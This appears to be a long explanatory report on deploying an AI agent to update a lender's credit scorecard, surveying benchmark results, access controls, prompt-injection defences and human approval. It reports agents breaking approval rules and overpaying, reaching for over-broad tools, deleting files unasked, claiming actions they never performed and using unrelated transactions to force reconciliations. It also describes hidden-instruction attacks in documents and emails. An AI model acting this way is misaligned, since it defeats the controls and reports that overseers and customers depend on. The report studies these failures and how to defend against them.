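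*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work across larger collections of files. Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote 480 tasks, a third of them in investment banking, set in 33 simulated projects with an average of 166 files each. Gemini 3 Flash did best in January 2026, completing 24.0% of tasks in an average run. On the banking tasks, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tied for first place with 27.3%. Newer models have since replaced all three. The leading models scored 5 to 7 percentage points lower when they had to create or edit a file than when they only had to reply. The file tasks could be harder in other ways, so the file work itself may not be the cause.

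### Changing a database under a written policy

Bank customer service resembles call 5 more closely, because the agent changes records that the bank relies on and has to follow the bank's rules. The τ-bench (tau-bench) family of tests puts an agent in conversation with a customer simulated by another language model. The original *τ-bench* (2024) covered shops and airlines. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a bank, τ-Banking, with 97 tasks such as replacing a lost card or disputing a payment. The agent has to find the bank's rules, and even some of its own tools, in 698 internal documents. Tasks need an average of 9.5 tool calls, compared with the seven for the furniture maker.

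Software grades each task by comparing the final database with the correct one, so an agent gets no credit for a good explanation if the record is wrong. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses a similar test of 516 support tasks, 104 of them at an online bank. In that test, a correct decision fails if the agent enters it in a nonstandard form. Such strict grading suits a scorecard, because if the agent writes "amber (watch)" where other systems search for "amber", the borrower will be missing from the list of amber accounts.

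The best agent in March 2026, running GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the τ-Banking tasks in an average run. When the researchers gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5, so finding the rules was just part of the difficulty. Today's models would probably score higher both with and without that help.

In about 23% of failures, the agent searched inefficiently or made an assumption when it should have asked or looked further. In about 5%, it did things in the wrong order. For example, the bank refuses to raise a credit limit while a dispute is pending, but many agents handle the two requests in the order the customer makes them. In about 4%, the agent took the customer's word for something it could have checked. One customer claims that the bank has approved all her disputes, and many agents pay out the credits even though the system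 last showed a dispute under review. The scorecard agent could make the same mistake if the furniture maker emailed to say that corrected accounts were already on file. The percentages are rough because a language model sorted the failures into groups.

### Keeping books from month to month

Bookkeeping is closest to the scorecard routine because the agent reads documents, compares them with existing records and posts the result. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks from the monthly close, when a company checks and completes its accounts for the month. Mercor, a company that builds tests for AI models, made the benchmark with Ramp, which sells finance software. For ten invented companies, the agents reconcile accounts, post entries, explain differences from budget and estimate expenses that suppliers have not yet billed. Accounting experts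 wrote an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each task.

Claude Fable 5 led in July 2026, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average. Fully correct answers were much rarer, and no model produced one in any run on 93 of the 160 tasks. Mercor had selected the material partly because three earlier models did badly on it, so routine bookkeeping is underrepresented. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that the best of 19 models was 77.3% accurate in a test of 101 accounting jobs by DualEntry, a software vendor. DualEntry has a commercial interest in showing that models need accounting software around them, but its tasks are probably closer to ordinary work.

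The three best models in APEX-Accounting usually found the right documents but used them wrongly. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a programme director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 of restricted money. A language model classified 74 of the three models' failures and attributed none to misused tools.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 made an error that is harder to notice in a law firm's accounts. It had to check the account where the firm records costs it pays on behalf of clients. The account and its supporting ledger both showed zero, so the model reported that they reconciled. It missed $23,500 of legal fees that belonged in that account but were recorded elsewhere as an ordinary expense. The two totals agreed because both left out the fees. The furniture maker's score, note and message also agreed with each other, but all gave the wrong cover of 1.30.

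Each of these tasks covers only one month-end. AccountingBench, a 2025 test from the AI research group Penrose, covered a full year at a real software company and compared the models' results with a qualified accountant's books. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, models came within 1% of the accountant's figures after the first month but became less accurate in later months.

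Early errors carry forward in bookkeeping because one month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. If an agent records a January payment in the wrong account, that account is still wrong in February, even if all the February work is correct. The agent then has to explain the old difference along with the new transactions, and may explain it wrongly. Penrose also found that when the books didn't match the bank's figures, some agents used unrelated transactions to close the gap.

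The lender should give the agent no way to remove a difference that the reconciliation script finds, because a check loses its value if the agent can pass it by changing the records. Totals also need to be calculated from the underlying entries. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* describes FinBalance, a test in which models turn documents into bookkeeping entries and then into a balance sheet. The models' reported balance sheets differed significantly from the ones their own entries produced.

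Old errors are less likely to carry over into the scorecard than into a ledger, as long as the agent computes cover from new accounts rather than its own notes. But removing all memory can also hurt performance. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated start-up for a year, with a scratchpad as the only way to keep information once the software cut older text. Use of the scratchpad was the strongest predictor of success. This is a reason to keep lasting facts available to the agent, even if the lender excludes its old notes from scoring.

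### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most leaderboards report how often an agent succeeds in a single attempt, but the lender runs its agent every month. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has a 43% chance of completing eight independent runs without failure (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of runs.

Pass^k measures this kind of reliability as the probability that an agent completes a task in all of k independent trials, averaged over the tasks. It is easily confused with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is useful when someone can compare the attempts and keep the good one, but it is of little use for scorecard updates, where a wrong attempt changes the record immediately.

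Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task. The estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k from all n. The formula gives the chance that k trials, drawn at random from those on record, all succeeded. With six successes in eight trials, pass^1 is 75%, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%, and pass^8 is zero.

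Vidgen and colleagues ran each model eight times on every APEX-Agents task, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model | Average run (pass@1) | At least one of eight (pass@8) | All eight (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash completed about 64 of 480 tasks (13.4%) in all eight trials, about 112 in some trials and about 304 in none. If every task were equally hard for it, it would succeed all eight times on only about one task in 90,000. The actual share is much higher because its successes cluster on the same tasks. The tasks it completes only sometimes are the riskiest for a lender, because the agent can pass a test on them and fail a month later. By contrast, if the agent always misreads scanned accounts, a single trial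 will reveal that, and the lender can send scans to a person.

Scores drop in the same way in the banking and accounting tests. In τ-Banking, the best pass^4 was 13.4%, about half the best single-run result. In APEX-Accounting, Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest pass@8, at 21.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest pass^8, at 2.6%, or about four of the 160 tasks.

Grading errors probably explain some of the accounting drop. The grading model wrongly rejected 21 of 820 criteria that human experts had accepted, or 2.6%. If those errors were random, a flawless answer to a task with ten criteria would pass 77% of the time, and eight flawless answers would all pass only 13% of the time. The errors more likely cluster on a few awkward criteria, which would make the effect smaller. But a strict measure over many criteria and runs magnifies any grading error, so 2.6% is probably too pessimistic.

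Software work shows a similar gap between occasional and regular success. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks it then used, but an 80% horizon of only about 25 minutes. Newer models can complete much longer tasks.

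METR cautions that these estimates have wide margins of error and that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work unattended for two hours. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with automatic scoring, which makes them tidier than most real work. A lender can't use the horizons to work out how long a credit review an agent could handle. Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for updating the scorecard.

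### What the tests leave out

None of these tests measures whether an agent can work out whom to notify, so an agent could do well on all of them and still send the furniture maker's amber rating to an owner who left the team in March. Both APEX benchmarks give agents email tools, but the graded result is a reply to whoever set the task or, in some APEX-Agents tasks, a file. In τ-Banking the customer is already in the conversation, so the agent doesn't have to work out whom to tell. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the banking tasks, also scores whether the agent told the customer every required fact, but the recipient is fixed there too.

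Another gap in APEX-Accounting is that its grading model receives only the agent's closing message, even for the 26 tasks about posting or updating entries. An agent that describes the right entry but never posts it could therefore pass. This is a real concern because Advani found that agents often claim to have completed actions that never took place. The τ-Banking method of comparing the final database gives much stronger evidence about how well agents write to records.

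Existing tests only partly check whether agents stay within their permissions. τ-bench gives agents explicit rules, so researchers can measure violations, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes. But the usual score depends on the outcome, and *τ-bench* acknowledges that an agent can get full marks after processing a return that the customer never confirmed. AppSci-Bench measures whether the agent follows the rules on verification but doesn't count the result in the score. If scored the same way, a scorecard agent that bypassed the approval gate would still pass if it set the correct red rating.

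Vidgen and colleagues did look for one kind of unauthorised action, deleting files when no task called for it. They found it in 36 of 30,720 runs. GPT-5.2 was responsible for 21 of those, about one in 180 of its runs, and at that rate an agent that reviews 400 borrowers would delete something about twice a month. (Tests with dishonest users, such as *FraudBench* (2026), which adds fraudulent callers to the τ-Banking setting, examine deliberate attacks.)

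Missing data rarely come up, because test designers usually make sure that every task has an answer. Under the APEX-Agents instructions, the agent must attempt the task and cannot ask for help. Benchek and colleagues excluded tasks that need a person's input, and acknowledge that knowing when to ask a question is a skill accountants use constantly. Finance Agent v2 gives zero to an agent that produces no answer within two hours. τ-Banking is a partial exception, because two of its 97 tasks check that the agent doesn't invent missing information. Agents that always produce an answer therefore lose little on these tests, whereas the lender needs the agent to record "not scored" when a borrower's accounts are missing.

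A benchmark score also applies to a particular combination of model and software. Poeltl and colleagues found large differences in pass rates when the same model ran in different products, although the accuracy of the figures changed much less. In APEX-Accounting, scores rose by only 1.2 percentage points on average when models ran in software modelled on Ramp's own, but one model's score rose by 7.5 points. A lender shouldn't assume that a vendor's agent will match the published score of the model inside it.

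A single score for a long task also does not show where the agent went wrong. *Staying on Task* (2026) describes an agent reconciling 20,000 invoice lines. If the final ledger is wrong, the agent may have looked up the wrong terms, miscalculated an adjustment, dropped one invoice or shifted every later entry to the wrong record. These errors need different fixes, so a lender should grade the agent's work on each borrower and each step separately.

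The realism of the test documents also matters. Mercor generated most of the APEX-Accounting files, and experts reviewed them. *Finch* is more realistic because it bases its 172 workflows on 1,710 spreadsheets from Enron and other financial institutions and keeps the originals' untidiness. Even those files won't resemble the accounts of 400 small borrowers.

The lender's own past cases are a better guide, if it tests enough of them. If the agent scores 60 randomly chosen borrowers without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would score 20 borrowers wrongly each month. Lowering the upper limit to 1%, or four borrowers a month, takes about 300 cases without a mistake. The lender should also separately test cases with missing accounts or recently changed owners, because a random sample may contain very few of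 them.

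## Limiting what an agent can read, write and send

A lender that has tested its agent on 300 past cases knows roughly how often the agent gets an ordinary score wrong. But the worst harm the agent could do in one night depends mostly on which requests the lender's systems accept from it.

The lender can restrict the agent with an instruction or an access rule. An instruction is a sentence in the prompt (the text the software sends to the model), such as "never change a score to red without approval". It makes the model less likely to request a forbidden action. An access rule is a setting in the database, or in the software that carries out tool calls, that makes the request fail even if the model outputs it.

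*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Some tasks required the agent to get approval through a queue before it moved money, but the payment tools also worked without approval. In nine of these tasks, the agents went ahead in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41. They had no approval in 31 of the 41 and changed the approved amount in the other ten. One agent running Google's Gemini 4 Argon saw that its revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 though it had approval for only $43,650. Grok 4.7 broke the rule in none of its 67 attempts, so some models follow such instructions much better than others. A payment tool that checked the queue itself would have stopped all 41 violations.

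Agents also tend to use broad powers when narrow ones would do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow-access tools and three broad-access tools, any of which could complete the task. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of the tasks. The three most careful models stayed below 10%, but even they sometimes turned to broad tools when tools failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only five tasks, but did so in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two. The failures were temporary connection errors, which a broader tool does not fix.

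In three small models, a written instruction to prefer narrow tools reduced the use of needlessly broad ones, but it helped less after tools had failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. After such training, one small model refused 86% of harmful requests instead of 22%, but its use of needlessly broad tools rose from 50% to 61%. If the lender's email system goes down for ten minutes, an agent that also has an administrator's tool may well try that tool, so the simplest remedy is not to give the agent one.

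### The minimum access for one borrower

The seven tool calls for the furniture maker show what access the agent needs. It doesn't need permission to work on all 400 borrowers at once, because the software starts a new text for each borrower and can change the permissions when it does.

| Place | What the agent may do | What the software refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Loan database | Read one borrower's minimum cover, debt service, reporting dates, registration number and owner | Any change, and any other borrower |
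| Accounts folder | Open that borrower's latest accounts | Adding, replacing or deleting files |
| Calculator | Run the contract's formula on named inputs | Any other formula |
| Scorecard | Read the current score; write this month's score, cover and source link | Changes to thresholds, owners, past months or scores set by a person |
| Credit file | Add one draft note | Editing, deleting or signing notes |
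| Messages | Trigger one message to the owner | Other recipients, attachments and outside addresses |
| Web and all other systems | Nothing | Everything |

The scorecard row needs field-level rights, which let an agent change some fields of a record but not others. Many systems grant write access to a whole table by default. If the scorecard table also holds the thresholds, an agent with that access could lower the green threshold from 1.25 to 1.15. The furniture maker's true cover of 1.20 would then be rated green, even though every figure in the file would be correct.

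The lender can go further and remove the agent's permission to set the colour. The agent would submit only the cash flow of 1,260 thousand and the page it came from. Code would then divide the cash flow by the debt service, get 1.20 and write amber. This takes almost no extra work if the contract's formula is already in code, and it means the model can't enter a green rating that doesn't follow from a figure.

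Letting an agent add to the credit file is much safer than letting it edit the file. In one Bank-World task on equipment finance, agents replaced an existing review note in 31 of 32 attempts, losing its statement that the supporting documents were already attached. An add-only file would have kept the old note.

A fixed recipient list works best when the model can't choose the address. The agent requests a "message to owner", and ordinary software looks up the owner in the loan database and the address in the staff directory. This prevents messages to strangers, but a message can still go to the wrong colleague if the loan database lists a previous owner.

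*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes least privilege at several levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the details of each request, how much data comes back, and what the agent may pass on to a helper agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that, in practice, an agent typically has the same access to every tool whether or not its task needs it. For the scorecard agent, the details of the request matter most. The tool should accept the furniture maker's customer number and reject any other. The returned data matter too, because a loan file may contain a guarantor's home address, which the agent doesn't need to calculate debt service cover.

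Tight rules also block legitimate work. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents and is unrelated to the two APEX benchmarks, argues that rules written in advance can't cover every open-ended task, and that rules strict enough to be safe also forbid work the user wanted. For example, the furniture maker might merge with its parent and file under a new registration number, or its owner might be on leave with a deputy in charge. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends counting false denials as well as prevented attacks. In a monthly routine, a false denial does little harm as long as the borrower shows up as "not scored" on somebody's list. It does more harm when staff respond to repeated denials by giving the agent wider access.

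### Why the agent needs its own login

Letting an agent use an analyst's login is the quickest way to start it, but gives it far more access than it needs. Suppose the analyst can open all 400 credit files and her mailbox, reassign owners, override scores, and email anyone. The agent could then do all of this too.

Most people leave most of their access unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and argues that excess access persists because its holders mostly never use it. An analyst who can reassign owners may never do so, and so nobody removes the permission. An agent that picks its own steps can't be relied on to leave that access unused. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recounts a news report of a similar gap in an Australian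 gym-booking system. An AI assistant booked classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved these steps, and the assistant couldn't reverse the removal.

A borrowed login also makes the audit trail unreliable. If the agent enters an amber rating under the analyst's name, nobody can tell later whether she or the agent made the judgment. When she changes jobs, the agent either stops working or keeps the access of someone who has left the department.

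The scorecard agent should therefore have its own identity, with credentials (a password, key or similar proof) that don't belong to any person. Short-lived credentials limit the access further. When the monthly run reaches the furniture maker, the scheduling software requests a token, a string of characters that identifies the agent and specifies the customer number, the month and the permitted actions. The token expires after ten minutes. The software around the model attaches the token to each tool call without showing it to the model, so a document can't trick the model into revealing it. The databases check the token on every call.

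If a token covers one borrower and expires after ten minutes, anyone who steals it gets only a few minutes' access to that borrower, whereas a stolen permanent password would give access to all 400 borrowers until someone noticed. The expiry time doesn't help if the agent itself is misled during those ten minutes, but the token's narrow scope still prevents the agent from touching the other 399 borrowers.

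If an analyst starts a run by hand, the log should include both the analyst's and the agent's names, and the run should have only the permissions they share. Otherwise, a junior analyst could use the agent to read files she can't open herself. Computer scientists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Official guidance on agent identities is still early. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project on telling agents apart from people, linking each agent to the user it acts for, and revoking its access. They consider existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which many companies already use to issue tokens. They also ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when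 nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take. The NIST centre in charge has since published a summary of the responses and is still collecting comments (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). Least privilege is hard to establish for a general office assistant, but much easier for the scorecard agent because it does the same job 400 times a month.

### Separating preparation from approval

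The scorecard agent currently approves its own scores. The lender can restore segregation of duties by letting the agent write only to a table of proposed scores. A different identity, which cannot edit the proposed scores, would then move them into the live scorecard.

*CFAgentBench* (2026), a test set in construction finance, models records as draft, posted or synced with another system, because most accounting systems in that industry require a manual posting step. An agent allowed to draft records but not post them fits such a system without new software.

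For a score that stays green, the second identity could belong to a checking program that compares dates, units and source links, provided that someone other than the agent's developer wrote it. A move to red could wait for a member of staff to approve it. In either case, the approval should cover one exact version of the proposal and lapse if anything in it changes. Five of the Bank-World breaches were payments $20.47 below the approved amount, and a system that compared the two figures would have rejected them.

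Approval by a second agent is a weaker control than it looks, because the second agent can have its own login and still run on the same model, read the same misleading page and make the same mistake. The lender's log would then show two identities even though the approval was, in effect, not an independent check.

When a company spreads access over several agents, their permissions can also combine to allow something no single agent could do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies this problem and proposes checking for it at the design stage. Suppose a staffing agent can change which employee owns a borrower's account, and the scorecard agent can message the owner. Together they could send the borrower's figures to a person of their choosing, which neither could do alone. People's permissions can combine in the same way, so somebody who can edit the scorecard agent's prompt, formula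 or permissions shouldn't also approve its scores.

### Instructions inside a borrower's accounts

Prompt injection lets someone who lacks a permission act through an agent that has it. The furniture maker can't open the lender's scorecard, but the agent can, and it also reads whatever the furniture maker sends. A PDF might contain an instruction in white letters on a white page, which a human reader wouldn't see. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with foreign partners, gives the example of phishing emails whose hidden instructions cause an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. A company that scores its suppliers faces the same risk when its agent reads their emails, and the damage could be much worse if the agent can also edit their bank details.

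To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, and the outside channel delivers the stolen data. An agent without all three can still go wrong, but it can't easily send one customer's secrets to another.

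The scorecard agent has to read untrusted accounts, so the lender must limit the private data it can read and its ability to send data out. A token for a single borrower restricts the agent to the furniture maker's own file, much of which the furniture maker supplied. A fixed internal recipient prevents the agent from addressing messages to outsiders. But a web address can contain data, so an agent that can open any web page can also send data out. A link or picture in a message can also send data out if the reader's computer fetches it from outside. The lender's software should therefore supply the link to the note.

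A borrower that only wants a better score can attack an agent that has far fewer permissions than data theft would require. The agent has to read the accounts and write the score, and these two permissions are enough for the attack. Because no data has to leave the firm, safeguards against data theft do little to protect the score.

ASD's guidance, as quoted in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, recommends never giving agents "broad or unrestricted access" and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out the scorecard agent, since borrowers' accounts are confidential and a wrong score can cause a company to lose its credit. A lender that uses the agent anyway needs to restrict its access more tightly than a general warning would suggest.

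### How often injected instructions work

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early test that researchers still use. It places agents in four simulated settings, one of them an online bank with 11 tools. The bank setting has 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and nine attacker goals, such as getting money sent to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 of the test's 629 cases. Software then checks the accounts to see whether the agent completed its task and whether it also carried out the attacker's goal.

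OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases when the planted text addressed the model and the user by name. More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed to complete the malicious task even when they tried to. The most effective defence required the agent to choose its tools before it read any outside material and blocked all other tools, which cut the attackers' success rate to 7.5%.

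That defence works when the job needs only read access and the attack needs write access. In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the job were also enough to carry out the attack. The same is true of scoring the furniture maker.

Most newer results come from system cards, in which developers report their own tests of a model. The tests differ, so the rows below don't form a ranking.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
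|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, test by Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| Same test | 10 | 33.6% |
| Same test | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding setting | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions hidden in content | Average rate | 3.77% |

*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, reports that attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The lower actual figures suggest that some situations resist almost any number of attempts while others fail quickly. A lender would want to know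 which of these describes its own workflow.

The setting made an even bigger difference for Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that attacks never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, also without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attackers had got through by the 200th attempt. The two tasks differ in many ways, so the interface may not be the only cause. Even so, a lender has good reason to give its agent a few narrow tools instead of letting it click through the same screens as an employee.

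Models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. These results don't establish that the problem is solved. As with the lender's 60 faultless borrowers, the absence of successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Anthropic also ran the browser test on its own software.

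AI agents are still much more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in documents than those a user types. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of those hidden in emails, files and other content. If a dishonest borrower hid an attack in every monthly filing, and each had an independent 3.77% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in a year would be 37%. Most borrowers will never try this, and one that does learns little from each failure. But a borrower could practise on the same public model, and those attempts wouldn't appear in the lender's logs.

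Filters outside the model lower the rate further. Anthropic reports that added safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 in a browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. But filters that look for suspicious text depend on malicious text looking different from ordinary text, as *APEX* points out. A false paragraph about "adjusted cash flow" looks like any other paragraph in a set of accounts. The detector in AgentDojo also raised false alarms that stopped many legitimate tasks.

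### Keeping the reader away from the tools

A lender can also design the system to limit what a successful injection can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs, several of which split the agent in two.

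For the furniture maker, one model reads the PDF of the accounts. It has no tools and can only fill in a form with the cash flow, currency, scale, period, registration number and page. Ordinary code checks the form, for example that the cash flow is a number and the dates match the period due, and rejects anything that fails. A second component, which has tools, receives the completed form but not the PDF. If the accounts contain an instruction to message an outsider, the first model may well treat it as genuine, but the form has no field for a recipient and the model has no way to send a message.

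Each borrower gets a separate reader, so text in one set of accounts can't affect another borrower's score. For tasks that need more flexibility, the acting model can work with a label such as "cash flow A" instead of seeing the value, and ordinary software puts in the real number when a tool needs it. CaMeL, a system from 2025, goes further. The model writes a short program for the whole task before anything reads the untrusted data, so the data can't add steps when the software runs the program on it.

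A related approach tracks where each value came from. The software could accept a recipient's address from the staff directory but refuse the same address from a borrower's PDF. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which controls the flow of information in this way and aims to block hidden instructions with fixed rules rather than probabilities.

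None of these designs guarantees that a number is correct. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails today's calendar to the user's boss. A planted instruction can't change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email. Similarly, the furniture maker's PDF can't make the lender's software send anything new, but it may still get the reader to enter 1,365 where the accounts show 1,260. The source-link check would catch this unless the borrower has also put the false number in the accounts, which is ordinary accounting fraud and can fool an analyst too.

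The draft note needs special care because it contains free text based on the accounts. A planted instruction could pass into the note and reach the agent again the following month. Excluding machine-written notes from scoring also prevents this.

These designs reduce the amount of work an agent can complete. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 33 need extra computing, 18 of them because they rely heavily on another language model. Most also can't support tasks in which the agent must read something to find out what to do next. Suppose the furniture maker emails that its new accounts are on its auditor's website. An agent with a fixed plan can't follow that up, so it records "not scored" and a person fetches the file. A few such cases are a minor drawback for a lender with a standard monthly routine, but an agent whose whole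 job is to chase missing documents would lose most of its usefulness.

Defences affect an agent's performance by different amounts. In AgentDojo, many defences slightly improved performance on ordinary tasks, probably because they repeated or emphasised the user's instructions, but every defended agent lost 15% to 20% of its performance on its assigned task when under attack. *LivePI* (2026) reports that a two-layer defence with seven custom rules stopped every attack and caused little disruption on 123 ordinary tasks. The rules protected resources specific to the test environment, such as passwords for digital wallets, so the result is weaker evidence about targets that nobody had anticipated. It does suggest that a few specific rules can be effective when the valuable resources are known, as they are in a loan book.

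### Correct access, wrong score

In another Bank-World task, agents had to credit a merchant's returns and charge the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. Every agent had permission to make both entries, and each entry looked reasonable alone. In a third task, agents divided a payout wrongly among the partners in a business in 15 of 32 attempts, giving one partner $165 too much and two too little. A limit on the total would not have caught these errors, because the agents paid out exactly $40,000 in every attempt.

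Permissions also don't ensure that an agent finishes its work. In the benchmark's single-turn tasks, agents reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of them. A scorecard agent could correctly conclude that the furniture maker is amber but fail to record the rating on the scorecard.

The run that used last quarter's accounts would also pass every access rule in the table. The agent reads the right borrower's folder, writes a permitted colour in a permitted field and messages the right owner, but the green score is wrong. Permissions limit the damage to one borrower and one month and protect the earlier notes, but a person or an automated check still has to notice that 1.30 is wrong.

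## Evidence on whether human approval catches mistakes

Bank employees were approving each other's payments and records long before banks used AI agents. An approval gate applies the same practice to an agent and can fail in the same ways.

### Two payments at Citibank

In August 2020, Citibank had to pay $7.8 million of interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. The payment was part of a deal to restructure $1.8 billion of loans, most of which were not due for another three years. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the bank's software calculated the interest and routed it to each lender. To complete the deal in that software, staff had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the loans in full, and redirect the principal to an account inside the bank.

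Citibank mistakenly sent out almost $900 million after one person prepared the entry, another checked it and a senior manager gave final approval. The trial court found that redirecting the principal required entries in three fields on the screen, and that the preparer had filled in only one. The checker and the manager also believed that one field was enough, so the screen looked right to them. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and the interest had to leave the bank anyway.

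The court initially let lenders keep about $500 million that they had refused to return, but that decision did not stand. In December 2022, Citibank settled with all ten lenders in the dispute, according to Law360's case page, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

In April 2024 the same bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, says that a payments employee and a second official, who had to check the transaction before the bank processed it, both missed the error. The Financial Times traced the amount to a rarely used backup screen that filled the amount field with 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete. A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit, and the bank reversed the credit several hours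 later. Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280* reports that no money left Citi, and that the bank called it an inputting error and said a payment of that size would not have gone through anyway.

The two employees who missed the error had the transaction in front of them, while the third caught it by noticing a problem with the bank's account balances (Fortune, 2025).

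Extra reviewers add much less when they all look at the same screen. If three reviewers each miss 40% of errors, and their misses are independent, only 6.4% of errors get past all three (0.4³). In the Revlon case, all three shared one wrong belief, so the extra checks did not protect against that error. Three people who read only the agent's note could likewise approve the furniture maker's false cover of 1.30, although any one of them could find the mistake by opening the accounts and checking the date.

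Neither case shows how often double checking works, because banks seldom publicise the errors that a second employee stops. Citi reportedly had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in one year (Lang, 2025, *Bank error in your favor*), but that count is hard to interpret without knowing how many payments there were and how many errors staff caught earlier.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can measure whether people catch mistakes because the researchers know which advice is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that divides automation bias into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. An owner makes an error of commission by accepting a false red, and an error of omission by looking no further when the agent wrongly leaves the furniture maker green.

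*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments in which 1,372 people solved short reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors.

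In one of the experiments, half the participants earned a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost reports that this raised the share of faulty advice they rejected from 20% to 42%, so they still failed to reject more than half. A credit analyst has more training and more to lose than someone solving puzzles for a small payment, but she gets much slower feedback. If she approves a false green, she may not find out until the borrower misses a payment.

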